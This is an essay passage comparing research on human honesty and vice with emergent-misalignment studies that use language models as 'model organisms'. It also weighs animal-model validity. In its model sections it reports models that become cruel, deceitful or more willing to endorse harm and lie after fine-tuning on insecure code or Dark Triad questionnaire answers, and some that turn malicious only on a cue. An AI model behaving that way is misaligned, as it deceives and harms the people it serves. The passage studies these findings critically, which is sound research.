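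### Honest in one place and dishonest in another

Before asking whether honest people also tend to be kind, we need to know whether people who are honest in one situation tend to be honest in another. Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May studied this in American schoolchildren from 1924 to 1929. According to Biola University's *Hugh Hartshorne*, the Religious Education Association had called for research on character and moral education, and most of the money came from John D. Rockefeller Jr.

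For *Studies in Deceit* (1928), Hartshorne and May gave nearly 11,000 children chances to cheat, lie or steal when they thought no adult would know. In one test, the children marked their own schoolwork with an answer key, after the researchers had secretly recorded their original answers. In another, they had to mark small circles with their eyes shut, which is so hard that a high score meant they had peeked. Other tests involved party games, athletic contests and coins left in a puzzle box.

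The average correlation between different kinds of test was about 0.23, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Children who copied from an answer key once were quite likely to do it again on a similar test, but copying was a poor predictor of whether they would keep a coin. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is mostly a set of specific habits. Roger Burton reanalysed their data in 1963 and also found some evidence of a general tendency, though a modest one.

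Gilbert Harman and John Doris later built a philosophical argument, known as situationism, on results like these. They argue that if people had robust traits such as compassion, they would behave fairly consistently across situations that call for compassion. But in experiments, small and morally irrelevant changes in the situation make a large difference to behaviour. For example, John Darley and Daniel Batson (1973) sent 40 theology students past a man slumped in a doorway. Of those with time to spare, 63 per cent stopped to help, compared with 10 per cent of those who believed they were late. Harman concludes that we may have no good reason to believe in character traits at all. Doris, in *Lack of Character* (2002), allows for "local" traits, such as being honest in exams, but doubts that they form a general trait of honesty.

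Seymour Epstein had already given psychologists a reply in 1979. A single act is a poor measure of anything, just as one exam question is a poor measure of mathematical ability. When he averaged people's behaviour and feelings over many days, one set of days predicted another much better than one day predicted the next. A standard formula shows how this works. If single tests correlate at *r* on average, then two sets of *k* similar tests should correlate at

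*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

If single tests correlate with each other at 0.23 on average, as Hartshorne and May found, two sets of nine tests would correlate at 0.73. So some children were more honest than others, even though no single test could reliably identify them.

William Fleeson (2001) reached a similar conclusion by having people report their behavior several times a day for two or three weeks. Most people behaved in nearly every way at some point, sometimes outgoing and sometimes withdrawn, but each person's average was very stable. Measures of everyday truthfulness show that it also varies with the occasion and with people's goals, but that some people remain more truthful than others over time.

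Averages only partly support the defender of virtue. By the same reasoning, even if we knew a child's average honesty perfectly, it would correlate at only about 0.48 with what the child did on one further test, leaving 77 per cent of the variation unexplained. A person can also have a stable average without being honest, for example by cheating at every third opportunity. The argument from aggregation defeats Harman's strongest claim, that there may be no traits, but it does little to answer the doubt that many people have virtues.

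The rates of bad answers in the insecure-code experiment are also averages. Like a child's score over a whole set of tests, they do not show how the model will answer the next question. Doris's local traits have a rough counterpart in models that turn malicious only when a cue appears.

### Do different vices share a common core?

Some morally relevant traits are only weakly related. The six traits of the HEXACO inventory, which include honesty-humility and conscientiousness, are meant to be largely independent, so a conscientious worker is not necessarily an honest one. Vices that involve using or hurting other people are much more closely related to each other.

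Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler proposed an explanation in *The Dark Core of Personality* (2018). They gave more than 2,500 people questionnaires on nine traits:

- egoism
- Machiavellianism (a cynical readiness to manipulate people)
- moral disengagement (finding excuses for doing wrong)
- narcissism
- psychological entitlement
- psychopathy
- sadism
- self-interest
- spitefulness

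People who scored high on one trait tended to score high on the others. The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which each answer depends partly on a general factor and partly on a factor for the specific trait. They call the general factor D. It is a tendency to benefit oneself at other people's expense, while ignoring, accepting or enjoying the harm, together with beliefs that justify doing so.

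*Measuring the Dark Core of Personality* (Moshagen, Zettler and Hilbig, 2019) later used seven samples totalling more than 165,000 people to develop questionnaires of 70, 35 and 16 items that measure D directly. Critics have asked whether D is new. Gordon Hodson and colleagues (2018) found that what narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy have in common is almost the same as low honesty-humility, with up to 90 per cent of the variation shared. Defenders of D reply that it is broader and includes, for example, the justifying beliefs. This dispute matters less here because both sides agree that these vices go together.

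Researchers disagree less often about what causes the correlation. University of Copenhagen's *Psychologists define 'the dark core of personality'* compares D, the dark core, to the general factor of intelligence, which Charles Spearman proposed because people who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others. The comparison is helpful, but a general factor proves little about its cause. In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues showed mathematically that separate abilities would produce a general factor if each one helped the others to grow, even without a single common cause. Similarly, we would expect a general factor of vice if one underlying disposition produced spite and entitlement, but also if spite and entitlement gradually made each other worse. Questionnaire items with overlapping meanings could also produce some of it.

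So D is good evidence that certain vices occur in the same people, but it cannot show whether one vice leads to the others. It also covers only some vices. D does not imply that a malevolent person is a coward or a glutton, and Protagoras's brave but unjust man could have a very high score.

### The same dark traits in people and in models

Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, measured three of these vices in people and then trained language models to have them. The three are narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, which psychologists call the Dark Triad. Few other studies have put human and model evidence side by side.

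In the human half, 318 people recruited online filled in a 27-item questionnaire on the three traits and another on empathy. They also played gambling games and a computer game about stealthily seizing resources, and did a task in which they could earn money by lying to someone. Finally, they judged whether to cause harm in a series of dilemmas, including some where the harm served a greater good and others where it was wrong under almost any moral theory. Complete data were available for 277 of them.

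Lulla and colleagues tested how well the other measures predicted each trait in people whose data they had held back. For psychopathy, the measures explained about 54 per cent of the variation, but the useful predictors were age, sex and two scales from the empathy questionnaire, not any of the behavioural tasks. For Machiavellianism the figure was 26 per cent, and the strongest behavioural predictor was willingness to cause harm for a greater good. For narcissism it was -9 per cent, so the predictions were worse than guessing the average every time.

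In their abstract, Lulla and colleagues identify "affective dissonance", or taking pleasure in other people's pain, as the central deficit connecting the three traits. But in the analysis meant to test this, the most central measure was affective resonance, or sympathy for others, which scored 1.21 compared with 1.00 for dissonance. When they added the behavioural tasks, the most central measure was a score from a balloon-inflating game. The safer conclusion is that people with dark traits report little sympathy for others, which psychologists already knew.

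In the half of the study on models, the researchers fine-tuned seven language models to give the highest-scoring answers on standard questionnaires for each trait. The Machiavellian training set had only 36 items. The researchers then tested the models on a different questionnaire, and on the same dilemmas and lying task that the people had faced.

| Training | Machiavellianism (1–5) | Narcissism (1–5) | Psychopathy (1–5) | Endorsed harm that serves no greater good | Lies told, out of 3 |
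|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 | 22% | 1.03 |
| Machiavellian answers | 4.22 | 3.60 | 3.86 | 54% | 1.43 |
| Narcissistic answers | 3.81 | 3.69 | 3.36 | 40% | 1.62 |
| Psychopathic answers | 3.96 | 3.44 | 3.58 | 50% | 1.53 |

Training a model on any one of the traits increased all three. Models trained on the opposite answers moved in the opposite direction, so this cannot be just a habit of choosing extreme answers. The narcissism result is the most interesting. Most narcissism items are about vanity and wanting admiration, though a few mention manipulation, and models trained on them endorsed pointless harm almost twice as often as before. This looks more like one vice leading to another than most of the results from training on insecure code or bad advice do. The Machiavellian models were also willing to cause harm, but that is unsurprising because a questionnaire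 about manipulating people is already about harming them.

The models broadly mirror the human data, as Lulla and colleagues say, but the two halves of the study measured different things. The researchers changed one trait in the models and saw the others change, while in people they only observed which traits and choices occurred together. To match the model experiment, they would have had to make some people more narcissistic and check whether those people became more willing to hurt others.

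The resemblance is also weaker in the details. Models trained to be narcissistic or psychopathic still scored highest on Machiavellianism, so the training did not produce three distinct characters. The narcissistic models told the most lies, and Lulla and colleagues connect this with their finding that lying predicted narcissism in people, but that finding comes from the analysis that did worse than guessing. The study shows a clear case of vices spreading in models, but we cannot use it to explain the familiar correlation the study found in people without evidence that vices spread in people too.

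### Does one bad act lead to another?

Psychologists have several names for the way wrongdoing spreads within a person. *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?* describes a "moral slippery slope", in which people who do a small wrong tend to repeat it and do worse. *The brain adapts to dishonesty* (2016), by Neil Garrett, Tali Sharot and colleagues, reports the best-known experiment on this. The researchers repeatedly asked 80 people to advise a partner on how much money was in a jar of pennies. In some rounds, participants could earn more by misleading the partner. Their lies started small and grew over the session, but only when they stood to gain. In the 25 participants whose brains were scanned, activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, declined as they kept lying. Larger declines were followed by larger increases in the next lie.

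The explanation is intuitive. Lying feels bad at first, and the feeling holds us back until we get used to it. But the neuroscientist Tom Johnstone said in Scientific American's *Liar, Liar* that the brain results needed replication in a larger sample. The behavioural result has not always been replicated. In the first experiment of *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, dishonesty tended to decline over time, though the researchers noticed this only in an exploratory analysis and suggest that a different payment scheme might account for it. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) observes that most experiments on dishonesty study single events, so there is less evidence on escalation than the idea's popularity suggests.

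Nils Köbis and colleagues found that serious corruption need not build up gradually. In their experiment, students played the head of a construction company bidding for contracts. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *When a "Golden Opportunity" to Bribe Arises, It's Hard to Pass Up*, some players could first invite an official to a banquet, which secured an advantage in a quarter of the later bidding rounds, and then take the official on holiday, which secured it in all of them. Others could offer the holiday immediately, at the same total cost. Pacific Standard's *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior* reports that among 86 students, the odds of serious bribery were 4.82 times higher when the holiday was available immediately than when the banquet came first. The researchers found the same pattern in further experiments. Perhaps people find it easier to excuse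 one large wrong than to decide twice to do wrong.

Even if lies do escalate, that is only one vice getting worse, and someone who tells bigger and bigger lies about pennies has not become cruel or cowardly. Research on moral licensing comes closer to measuring effects across different kinds of conduct, but the hypothesis is that people who have just done something good feel entitled to do something bad, which is the opposite of spread. A related hypothesis, moral cleansing, is that people who have done wrong try to make up for it. If that is right, a bad act should sometimes make a person behave better for a while.

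In a licensing experiment, Nina Mazar and Chen-Bo Zhong (2010) found that students who had shopped in an online store full of environmentally friendly products later cheated and stole more than students who had shopped in an ordinary one. Jan Urban and colleagues (2019) tried to replicate this three times and reported that buying green products did not make people cheat. A 2015 meta-analysis of 91 licensing studies by Irene Blanken and colleagues estimated an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations, which is fairly small. When Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott (2019) corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the estimate dropped to roughly zero or about 0.2, depending on the method. Licensing may still occur in some circumstances, but it is too uncertain to count as strong evidence against spread.

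In *The Counterfeit Self*, the human study that most resembles the insecure-code experiment, Gino, Norton and Ariely (2010) gave 85 female students designer sunglasses worth about $300 and told half of them that the glasses were fakes. While wearing the glasses, the students had five minutes to search 20 grids for pairs of numbers that added up to ten. They then threw away their worksheets and reported their own scores, for 50 cents a correct answer. The researchers had marked the worksheets so they could check the scores later. Of the students who believed their glasses were fake, 71 per cent exaggerated their scores, compared with 30 per cent of the others.

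The computer had told these students that they seemed to prefer counterfeits, which might have affected how they saw themselves. In a second experiment, 91 students knew that their glasses had been assigned at random. The result was almost the same, with 69 per cent of those wearing "fake" glasses cheating and 26 per cent of the others. The two groups solved about the same number of grids, 7.0 and 6.5 on average, but those with "fake" glasses claimed to have solved 9.7 and the others 7.3. Gino and colleagues argue that wearing a fake makes people feel like frauds, and that this feeling makes them more likely to cheat.

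There are strong reasons not to rely on this finding. No independent replication appears to have been published. Since 2021, Gino has faced accusations of fabricating data in at least four other studies, which she denies. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025, and in November 2026 a federal judge ruled against her on all eight claims in her lawsuit against the university (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial*). She has asked the judge to reconsider one of them (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*). If the finding were reliable, it would mean that a small inauthentic act can change how a person sees themselves, and that the new self-image affects conduct unrelated to sunglasses, much as a fine-tuned model seems to take on a bad persona.

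Data Colada, a blog on research methods, published what it called evidence of fraud in four of Gino's papers. The sunglasses paper is not one of them, but one of the four makes a closely related claim, that feeling inauthentic makes people feel immoral. Many Co-Authors, a project that records where the data in Gino's papers came from, lists her as having collected the data for all four sunglasses experiments, though it relies on co-authors' answers and doesn't check them. None of this shows that anything is wrong with the sunglasses data, but it does mean that other researchers need to replicate the result before anyone builds on it.

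A related finding has already failed such a test. The number-grid task comes from a 2008 paper which reported that people cheat less after trying to recall the Ten Commandments. The Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Project Investigates Effect of Moral Reminders on Cheating Behavior* reports that nineteen laboratories repeated that experiment with 4,674 people and could not reproduce the effect. The task can still measure cheating, but the failed replication suggests that brief reminders and props may affect honesty less than the early experiments implied.

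### What would a direct test in people look like?

None of these experiments taught people one specific kind of wrongdoing and later measured unrelated conduct. The sunglasses study came closest, but wearing fake sunglasses for a few minutes is hardly a vice. The students also cheated while they still had the glasses on, so a mood would explain the cheating as well as a change in character would.

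A better test might hire people for two weeks to write short descriptions of second-hand goods. The researchers would assign them to three groups at random:

- The first group would write descriptions that hide a defect from buyers.
- The second would write the same misleading descriptions, but for a course that teaches shoppers to spot them.
- The third would write honest descriptions.

The first two groups would do identical work for different purposes. This follows the most informative comparison in the insecure-code experiment, where training on flawed code did much less damage when users had asked for the flaws. No real buyer would see the descriptions, and the researchers would tell participants so at the end.

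About a month later, a separate team with no visible connection to the job would measure how the participants behaved. The delay would help rule out a passing mood. The team should be separate because people who have been paid to deceive may simply conclude that this employer doesn't mind dishonesty, and be dishonest only while dealing with it. Some measures should be close to the wrongdoing they were trained in, such as whether participants mention a fault in something they are selling. Others should be far from it, such as whether they return an overpayment, keep a promise to a stranger, or make a small sacrifice to spare someone else discomfort.

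If vice spreads, the first group should do worse than the other two on both the close and distant measures. If Doris is right about local traits, the first group should do worse only on the close ones. If people try to make up for what they have done, that group might even do better on some measures. Aristotle's thesis does not predict any of these results, since a person can fall short of full virtue and still return the money.

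The test would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations at the usual threshold for statistical significance. The groups in the first two sunglasses experiments had between 42 and 46 people, which gives the same chance only for effects of about 0.6 or larger. Some people might also quit because they objected to deceiving buyers. If the researchers analysed only those who stayed, the first group would look worse simply because its most scrupulous members had left, so they should follow up everyone they assigned, including those who quit.

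A negative result would be hard to interpret. Ethics committees would allow only mild and temporary wrongs, and two weeks of misleading adverts is a small part of a person's life, whereas insecure code was all of GPT-4o's additional training. People who were unaffected by two weeks of such work might still become worse over a career of it. Researchers can also fine-tune identical copies of a model, so they know what each copy was like beforehand. With people, they would need to measure everyone's conduct both before and after the job to tell whether the whole group had become slightly worse or a few members had become much worse.

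## What does the use of mice in medicine teach about carrying a finding over to people?

Nobody can deliberately give people a serious vice to see whether other vices follow. Medical researchers face a similar problem when they want to know whether a chemical causes cancer. They usually begin with mice or rats and then have to decide how far the result applies to people. Some scientists want to use language models in the same way. They regard a result in a model as worth having but unproven in humans until someone repeats it in people.

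In *Should psycholinguists use LLMs as "model organisms"?*, Sean Trott argues for this approach in the study of language. Neuroscientists can use electrodes to learn what single neurons do in a rat's brain, and can disable particular neurons to see what changes. Rats have no language, so language researchers have never had an animal they could study this way. A language model partly fills this gap because researchers can record the activity of every unit in the network and switch units off. Researchers who study character have much the same problem, because rats can be aggressive but cannot break promises.

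Trott accepts that findings may fail to generalise, and mentions a Twitter account, Just Says In Mice, that adds "in mice" to reports of medical research that leave it out. But psychologists already rely on another limited stand-in for people in general, the English-speaking undergraduate, and their results are still useful. The comparison is a little generous to language models, because undergraduates, however unusual, have whatever produces guilt and temptation in people, and we do not know that a model has anything like it.

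Lelonkiewicz, in *What can we learn from stochastic parrots?*, argues that models can be useful even if they only imitate us, since scientists also learn about cognition from parrots, baboons and rats. Experiments on models narrow down the hypotheses, and he calls replicating the finding in humans the "final necessary step". His own example comes from research on statistical learning, the way people pick up regularities from what they see and hear. A language model's responses suggested a hypothesis about language processing, which experiments on people later confirmed.

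### How do researchers judge an animal model?

Depression is probably the best comparison with character, because it also involves thoughts and motives that nobody can observe directly in an animal. As Belzung and Lemoine (2011) explain in *Criteria of validity for animal models of psychiatric disorders*, most researchers who use animal models of depression rely on three standards that Paul Willner proposed in 1984:

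- A model has face validity if the animal's condition looks like the patient's, with similar symptoms and no symptoms that patients lack.
- It has construct validity if the animal's condition also has the same kind of cause, so that a theory of one can explain the other.
- It has predictive validity if treatments that help patients also help the animal, and treatments that do nothing for patients do nothing for the animal.

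*Evaluating the validity of animal models of mental disorder* (Van den Berg, 2022) applies these standards to Martin Seligman's experiments on learned helplessness. Seligman gave some dogs electric shocks they could not escape. When he later made escape possible, these dogs passively accepted the shocks. The model's predictive validity was good, because several kinds of antidepressant reversed the helplessness and drugs that don't treat depression did not. Its face validity was mixed. The dogs had many symptoms like those of depressed people, but helplessness also occurs in other psychiatric disorders. Its construct validity depends on whether believing that one is helpless causes depression.

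After training on insecure code, GPT-4o becomes cruel and deceitful on many subjects, which gives it some face validity as a model of a corrupted person. But fine-tuned models also have symptoms that people lack, such as turning malicious when a prompt mentions a fishing trip. Construct validity would require malice to spread across subjects for the same reason in models and in people, and nobody has shown that it spreads this way in people.

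Predictive validity is even harder to establish. Psychiatrists already had antidepressants to try on the dogs. To test a model of dishonesty this way, we would need some treatments known to make people more honest and some known not to. Moral psychology has very few treatments known to work. Recalling the Ten Commandments once seemed to make people more honest, but since the failed replication it is more useful as an example of a treatment that doesn't work. If a language model cheated less after the same reminder, that would count against it as a model of human honesty.

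Belzung and Lemoine report that some researchers consider predictive validity crucial, while others put construct validity first. Which matters more seems to depend on the purpose. A company can screen drugs without knowing why the dogs recover, but someone who wants to explain how dishonesty spreads in people needs to know why it spreads in the model.

Van den Berg also describes how researchers narrowed what they try to model. In the middle of the twentieth century, some hoped to reproduce a whole psychiatric syndrome in an animal. By the early 2000s, researchers commonly modeled one component instead, such as the loss of pleasure in depression. The same change might help with character, because a model of how lying becomes easier with practice has to resemble people in far fewer ways than a model of wickedness does.

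### How often do results in animals hold in people?

In *Analysis of animal-to-human translation*, Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024) collected 122 reviews covering 367 treatments for 54 diseases and checked how far each treatment had progressed. The table covers treatments whose first animal experiment was more than ten years old.

| Type of disease | Treatments | Reached any human study | Reached a randomised trial | Approved |
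|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 281 | 50% | 40% | 5% |
| Cancer | 15 | 73% | 47% | 20% |
| Muscles, bones and joints | 13 | 100% | 62% | 15% |
| Heart and circulation, including stroke | 166 | 34% | 29% | 1% |
| Mental health | 16 | 50% | 31% | 0% |

The figure for mental health is discouraging for anyone interested in character, but it comes from only 16 treatments. Even if the true approval rate were 5 per cent, a sample of that size would contain no approved treatments about 44 per cent of the time.

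The 5 per cent approval rate does not show that 95 per cent of animal findings are false of people. Ineichen and colleagues counted treatments that scientists had tested in animals, whether or not they worked, though *The 5% Problem*, an article on how scientists have responded to the figure, describes it as the approval rate for treatments that succeed in animals. A treatment that works in both animals and people may also fail to win approval because of its side effects or cost.

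Ineichen and colleagues also report 86 per cent "concordance" between animal and human studies, but this figure is much less impressive than it sounds. For 62 treatments, they compared the share of human studies with positive results to the same share for animal studies, and the pooled ratio was 0.86. A treatment with positive results in half of its animal studies and half of its human studies would get a perfect ratio of 1, although we wouldn't know whether it worked. Across the 62 treatments, 79 per cent of animal studies had positive results, compared with 50 per cent of randomised trials in people.

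The success rate also depends on which treatments one counts. *Animal to human translation*, a review of published success rates, describes a study of 101 articles in which researchers used animal data to promise a new way of treating or preventing disease. Of these ideas, 16 had been tested in clinical trials, and 12 of those had a positive result. The success rate was therefore 75 per cent among the ideas tested in people, but only 12 per cent among all the ideas.

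Some of the failures come from badly designed experiments, not from differences between species. Ineichen and colleagues point out that many animal studies do not assign treatments at random, or do not hide from the experimenters which animals received the drug. In one review they discuss, the benefit of 37 stroke treatments shrank between animal studies and early human trials, and again in large trials. Procedures also differ. In research on cardiac arrest, animals typically received drugs about 9.5 minutes after their hearts stopped, compared with about 19.4 minutes for people.

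### One set of data, two conclusions

Scientists can disagree about whether mice resemble people even when they look at the same measurements. In *Genomic responses in mouse models poorly mimic human inflammatory diseases* (2013), Seok, Warren and colleagues measured gene activity in the white blood cells of 167 patients with severe injuries, 244 patients with burns, and four healthy volunteers given a small dose of a bacterial toxin. They compared these people with mice in corresponding conditions, using 4,918 genes that also exist in mice and whose activity had changed markedly in the people.

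Burns and other injuries changed the activity of human genes in very similar ways. The squared correlation between the two sets of changes was 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match. It was never above 0.09 between any mouse condition and any human one. Only 47 to 63 per cent of the genes changed in the same direction in both species, and chance alone would give 50. Seok and colleagues noted that nearly 150 trials had tested drugs to block inflammation in critically ill patients, and all had failed.

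Two years later, Takao and Miyakawa (2015) published *Genomic responses in mouse models greatly mimic human inflammatory diseases*. They used the same data but considered only genes whose activity had changed significantly in both species. Between 77 and 93 per cent of these changed in the same direction, and the correlations ranged from 0.43 to 0.68.

Both sets of figures can be correct, because the two teams asked different questions. Seok and colleagues asked whether genes that respond in people respond similarly in mice. Takao and Miyakawa asked whether genes that respond in both species respond similarly, which leaves out every gene that did not respond in mice. Some of the gap also arises because Seok and colleagues squared their correlations. Squaring Takao and Miyakawa's gives about 0.18 to 0.46.

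Neither of these quite shows how often a change found in mice also occurs in people, which is what a scientist with a new result in mice needs to know. Seok and colleagues came closer when they repeated their analysis starting from the genes that had changed in mice. The correlations involving mice rose, but to no more than 0.22, which seems to me a point in the team's favour. The argument has continued, however. *Transcriptional Response in a Sepsis Mouse Model* later favoured the mouse model, and *Defining the optimal animal model for translational research* attributes the dispute to the lack of a standard way to analyse such data.

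Moral psychologists could easily repeat this dispute with language models. If they counted only the effects that appear in both models and people, most would probably go in the same direction, but the agreement would look worse if they started from every effect known in people, including those absent in models. They should therefore choose the effects before they see the results, and include some that were first found in models.

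### Shared descent and shared words

Someone might expect a clear result from a well-designed experiment on mice to hold in people because mice and people share ancestors, because the same process occurs in both, or because earlier results in mice have often held in people.

The philosopher Daniel Steel discusses the appeal to ancestry in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). He calls the simplest policy "simple induction", which is to assume that a finding carries over unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, Trott points out that this policy, oddly, makes the inference easier the less we know about the two species, because we will have fewer reasons for doubt.

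LaFollette and Shanks (1996) argue in *Causal Disanalogy I* that evolution also gives us reason to expect differences between species. Species adapt to different surroundings, and a change in one organ often requires changes in others. Two species can therefore perform the same function in different ways.

We share ancestors with mice, so we expect a mouse to have parts like ours, such as a liver that works in roughly the same way. Language models share no ancestors with us, but they learned from human text. We expect a model to produce words like ours because the training program adjusted the network until it did. This gives us much less reason to think that the words come from a similar process.

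A mouse's response to a drug is also independent of the medical literature, whereas a language model may have been trained on the study it seems to confirm. Flórez Sánchez (2025), in *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research*, notes that researchers need to check that a simulation isn't just repeating memorised material. This is easiest with models such as Olmo 3, whose training text is public, but it is safer to use human experiments that nobody has published yet.

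### Shared mechanism

LaFollette and Shanks set out what an animal must be like if we are to use it to learn about causes in people:

1. The animal and people share certain causal properties.
2. Those properties are causes or effects of the finding in the animal.
3. There are no causally relevant differences between the animal and people.

The third condition causes most of the difficulty. An animal may lack a part that people have, or have the same parts connected differently. Experimenters may also cause a medical condition in a way that never happens in people, or treat it differently than doctors do in people, as in the research on cardiac arrest.

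Language models may differ from us in all of these ways. If lies grew in the penny-jar experiment because an emotional response faded, a model with no such response lacks the relevant part. A model may represent guilt well enough to describe it without this affecting whether it lies. And people don't become dishonest by studying 6,000 examples of bad code with no other experiences in between.

But condition 3 is too strict. LaFollette and Shanks admit that even two members of the same species may not meet it, and we do learn about some people by studying others. *Models and mechanisms* requires any account of animal research to explain how we can draw conclusions despite causally relevant differences. It seems enough to require that no difference would change the particular conclusion we want to draw. LaFollette and Shanks could reply that we rarely know whether this is so before testing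 people, and they would be right about language models and character.

The usual evidence that a model works as people do is that it behaves as they do. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that this inference is often a fallacy. Applied to honesty, it goes like this:

1. If a model refuses bribes by the same process as people, it will refuse them in the same situations as people.
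2. The model refuses bribes in the same situations as people.
3. So it refuses them by the same process as people.

Guest and Martin compare a clockwork clock with a digital one to show that the conclusion does not follow. The two clocks may always display the same time, but no one could learn how the digital one works by opening the clockwork one.

They also accuse researchers of counting the evidence unevenly. Anyone who treats an image-recognition network's successes as evidence that it shares a mechanism with human vision has to count its failures as evidence against that. For example, a change to a photograph of a panda that is too small for a person to notice can make a network label it a gibbon. Researchers who had taken the network's successes as evidence that it sees as we do usually respond by suggesting improvements to the network, rather than concluding that it sees differently.

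Guest and Martin are right that the argument is invalid as a deduction, but matching behaviour can still be evidence of a shared mechanism when it would otherwise be surprising. If two clocks both ran slow in cold rooms and stopped whenever someone slammed the door, we would suspect that they had similar mechanisms. A match between language models and people is usually not surprising, because developers trained the models to write what people write. It would be stronger evidence if it involved something people do without noticing, and so never write about.

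### The extrapolator's circle

To know that a mouse is a good model of some human disease, we need to know how the disease works in people. But if we already knew that, we wouldn't need the mouse. Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle.

Steel's solution, comparative process tracing, is to break a process into stages and compare the model with the target at the stages where a difference is most likely to matter. We may be able to observe some stages in people even when we can't run the whole experiment on them. His main example is aflatoxin, a poison produced by moulds that causes liver cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. People exposed to it get more cancer, but this is only a correlation, and it would be unethical to feed it to people to test whether it is the cause. Rats and mice are equally distant relatives of ours, so shared descent doesn't help us choose between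 them.

Researchers therefore compared how the three species process the poison. The first stage of its breakdown is similar in all of them. At the next stage, mice make the poison harmless very effectively, but rats and humans do not. In rats, what remains attaches to DNA in the liver and causes a particular kind of mutation, and the same mutation appears in human cells in a dish. The rat was therefore the better model. Rats also had less of the poison attached to their DNA than people did, so their cancer risk may be a lower limit for ours. (Trott adds that a sceptic would want to see rat cells in a dish as well, in case the dish explains some of the difference.)

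We could try the same method on emergent misalignment. In GPT-4o, training on bad examples strengthened the toxic persona feature, which then produced malice on other subjects. In people, repeated deception might similarly change how they see themselves, and so make them dishonest elsewhere. Researchers could check the middle step by asking people how they see themselves before and after a job that involves mild deception. If their self-image didn't change, we would have good reason to doubt that the explanation for GPT-4o also applies to people.

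If their self-image had changed, we would have learned less than the toxicologists, who compared the same molecule attached to the same DNA in two species. A persona feature and a person's self-image have little in common except how we describe them, and no established theory implies that one must play the role of the other. Trott has a similar worry about the social sciences in general, where it is harder to say what counts as a mechanism.

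The circle is less of a problem for character than for poisons in one respect, because we can give people chances to tell small lies but can't give them aflatoxin. For mild wrongdoing, a language model can help researchers decide which human experiment to run. For serious wrongdoing, such as the gradual corruption of a police officer, we can't run the experiment, and we also lack the chemistry that helps toxicologists carry findings over from animals to people.

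### A record of success

Some scientists think these questions about mechanism don't matter much, because animal experiments have worked. LaFollette and Shanks discuss this defence in *Evading Causal Disanalogy* (1996). Flórez Sánchez describes a similar position on language models called reliabilism, the view that we may trust a simulation we don't understand if it has usually been right before. The opposing view is that a bad procedure can produce correct results, so we also need to know how the simulation works.

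Reliabilism seems reasonable when there is a long record of similar cases. People used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. But a record has to include the failures. Lelonkiewicz's confirmed hypothesis shows that a language model can lead to a discovery about people, but we also need to know how many other hypotheses from models were wrong. And since his example concerns language, we may not learn much from it about honesty or cruelty.

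Bayes' rule shows what such a record would be worth. Suppose, purely for illustration, that psychologists have 1,000 hypotheses about experiences that make people less honest, and that 300 of them are true. Before any experiment, each hypothesis has a probability of 0.3. The psychologists test all of them on a language model. When an effect exists in people, the model shows it 80 per cent of the time. When an effect does not exist in people, the model still shows it 40 per cent of the time. The probability that an effect is real, given that the model shows it, is

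(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.52 ≈ 0.46.

So the result in the model has raised the probability from 0.3 to 0.46, and the effect is still more likely than not to be absent in people. The answer changes a good deal if the model shows false effects more or less often:

| How often the model shows a false effect | Real effects shown | False effects shown | Probability that an effect it shows is real |
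|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 240 | 70 | 0.77 |
| 40% | 240 | 280 | 0.46 |
| 80% | 240 | 560 | 0.30 |

The model shows 80 per cent of the real effects in every row, so a high success rate on known effects is not enough to make its new findings credible. We also need to know how often it shows effects that people lack. To find out, researchers have to test models on hypotheses that failed in people as well as on famous successes.

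We might expect the result in the last row if a model was trained on the published studies. It may reproduce a published effect whether or not the effect is real, in which case its agreement adds no evidence. For example, a model might cheat less after a reminder of the Ten Commandments because its training data included the 2008 paper, though the data may also have included reports of the failed replication.

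The starting probability matters as well. If only 5 per cent of the hypotheses were true, and the model showed an effect for just 10 per cent of the false ones, a positive result would raise the probability that a hypothesis is true to only about 0.30. The most surprising findings from language models most need a human experiment, because they were the least likely to be true at the start.

### What are the advantages of language models worth?

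Language models have practical advantages over mice. Researchers can fine-tune one copy of a model and leave an identical copy alone, so that, apart from chance, any difference between them comes from the fine-tuning. They can also easily repeat an experiment thousands of times. This should remove many of the faults that Ineichen and colleagues found in animal studies, so we can be more confident about what happened in the model, but it does not make the model any more like a person.

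Repeating a test on the same model is less useful than it seems. If the model shows an effect that people lack, it will probably show it every time, so repetition doesn't lower the 40 per cent in the example. Testing a different model is more useful, provided that the two models make their mistakes independently. If two independent models with the same error rates both showed an effect, the probability that people have it too would rise from 0.46 to 0.63. In practice, most large models are trained on much of the same text and probably share many of their mistakes.

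Ineichen and colleagues note that drugs that work across a variety of laboratories tend to do better in people. The effects of training on insecure code differ greatly between models, so by the same reasoning the finding is less likely to carry over to people than the original GPT-4o result suggested.

Access to the network's internals may be the most valuable advantage, because it can help researchers recognise effects that are unlikely to carry over to people. Toxicologists could set aside the mouse's resistance to aflatoxin once they knew how its liver disposed of the poison. Similarly, if the spread of a vice in a language model depended on the format of the training examples, psychologists would have little reason to look for the same effect in people. The insecure-code experiments have already produced some evidence of such a dependence. Researchers can't apply this check to closed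 models unless the companies that own them allow it.

Even an unreliable model could save psychologists a lot of work. Suppose, in the example, that human experiments always gave the right answer. If psychologists tested the 1,000 hypotheses on people in random order, they would need about 3.3 experiments for each real effect they found. If they tested only the effects that the model had shown, they would need about 2.2, or 1.3 if the model showed false effects only 10 per cent of the time. But they would not find the 60 real effects that the model had missed.

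## How closely do models reproduce people's moral judgments?

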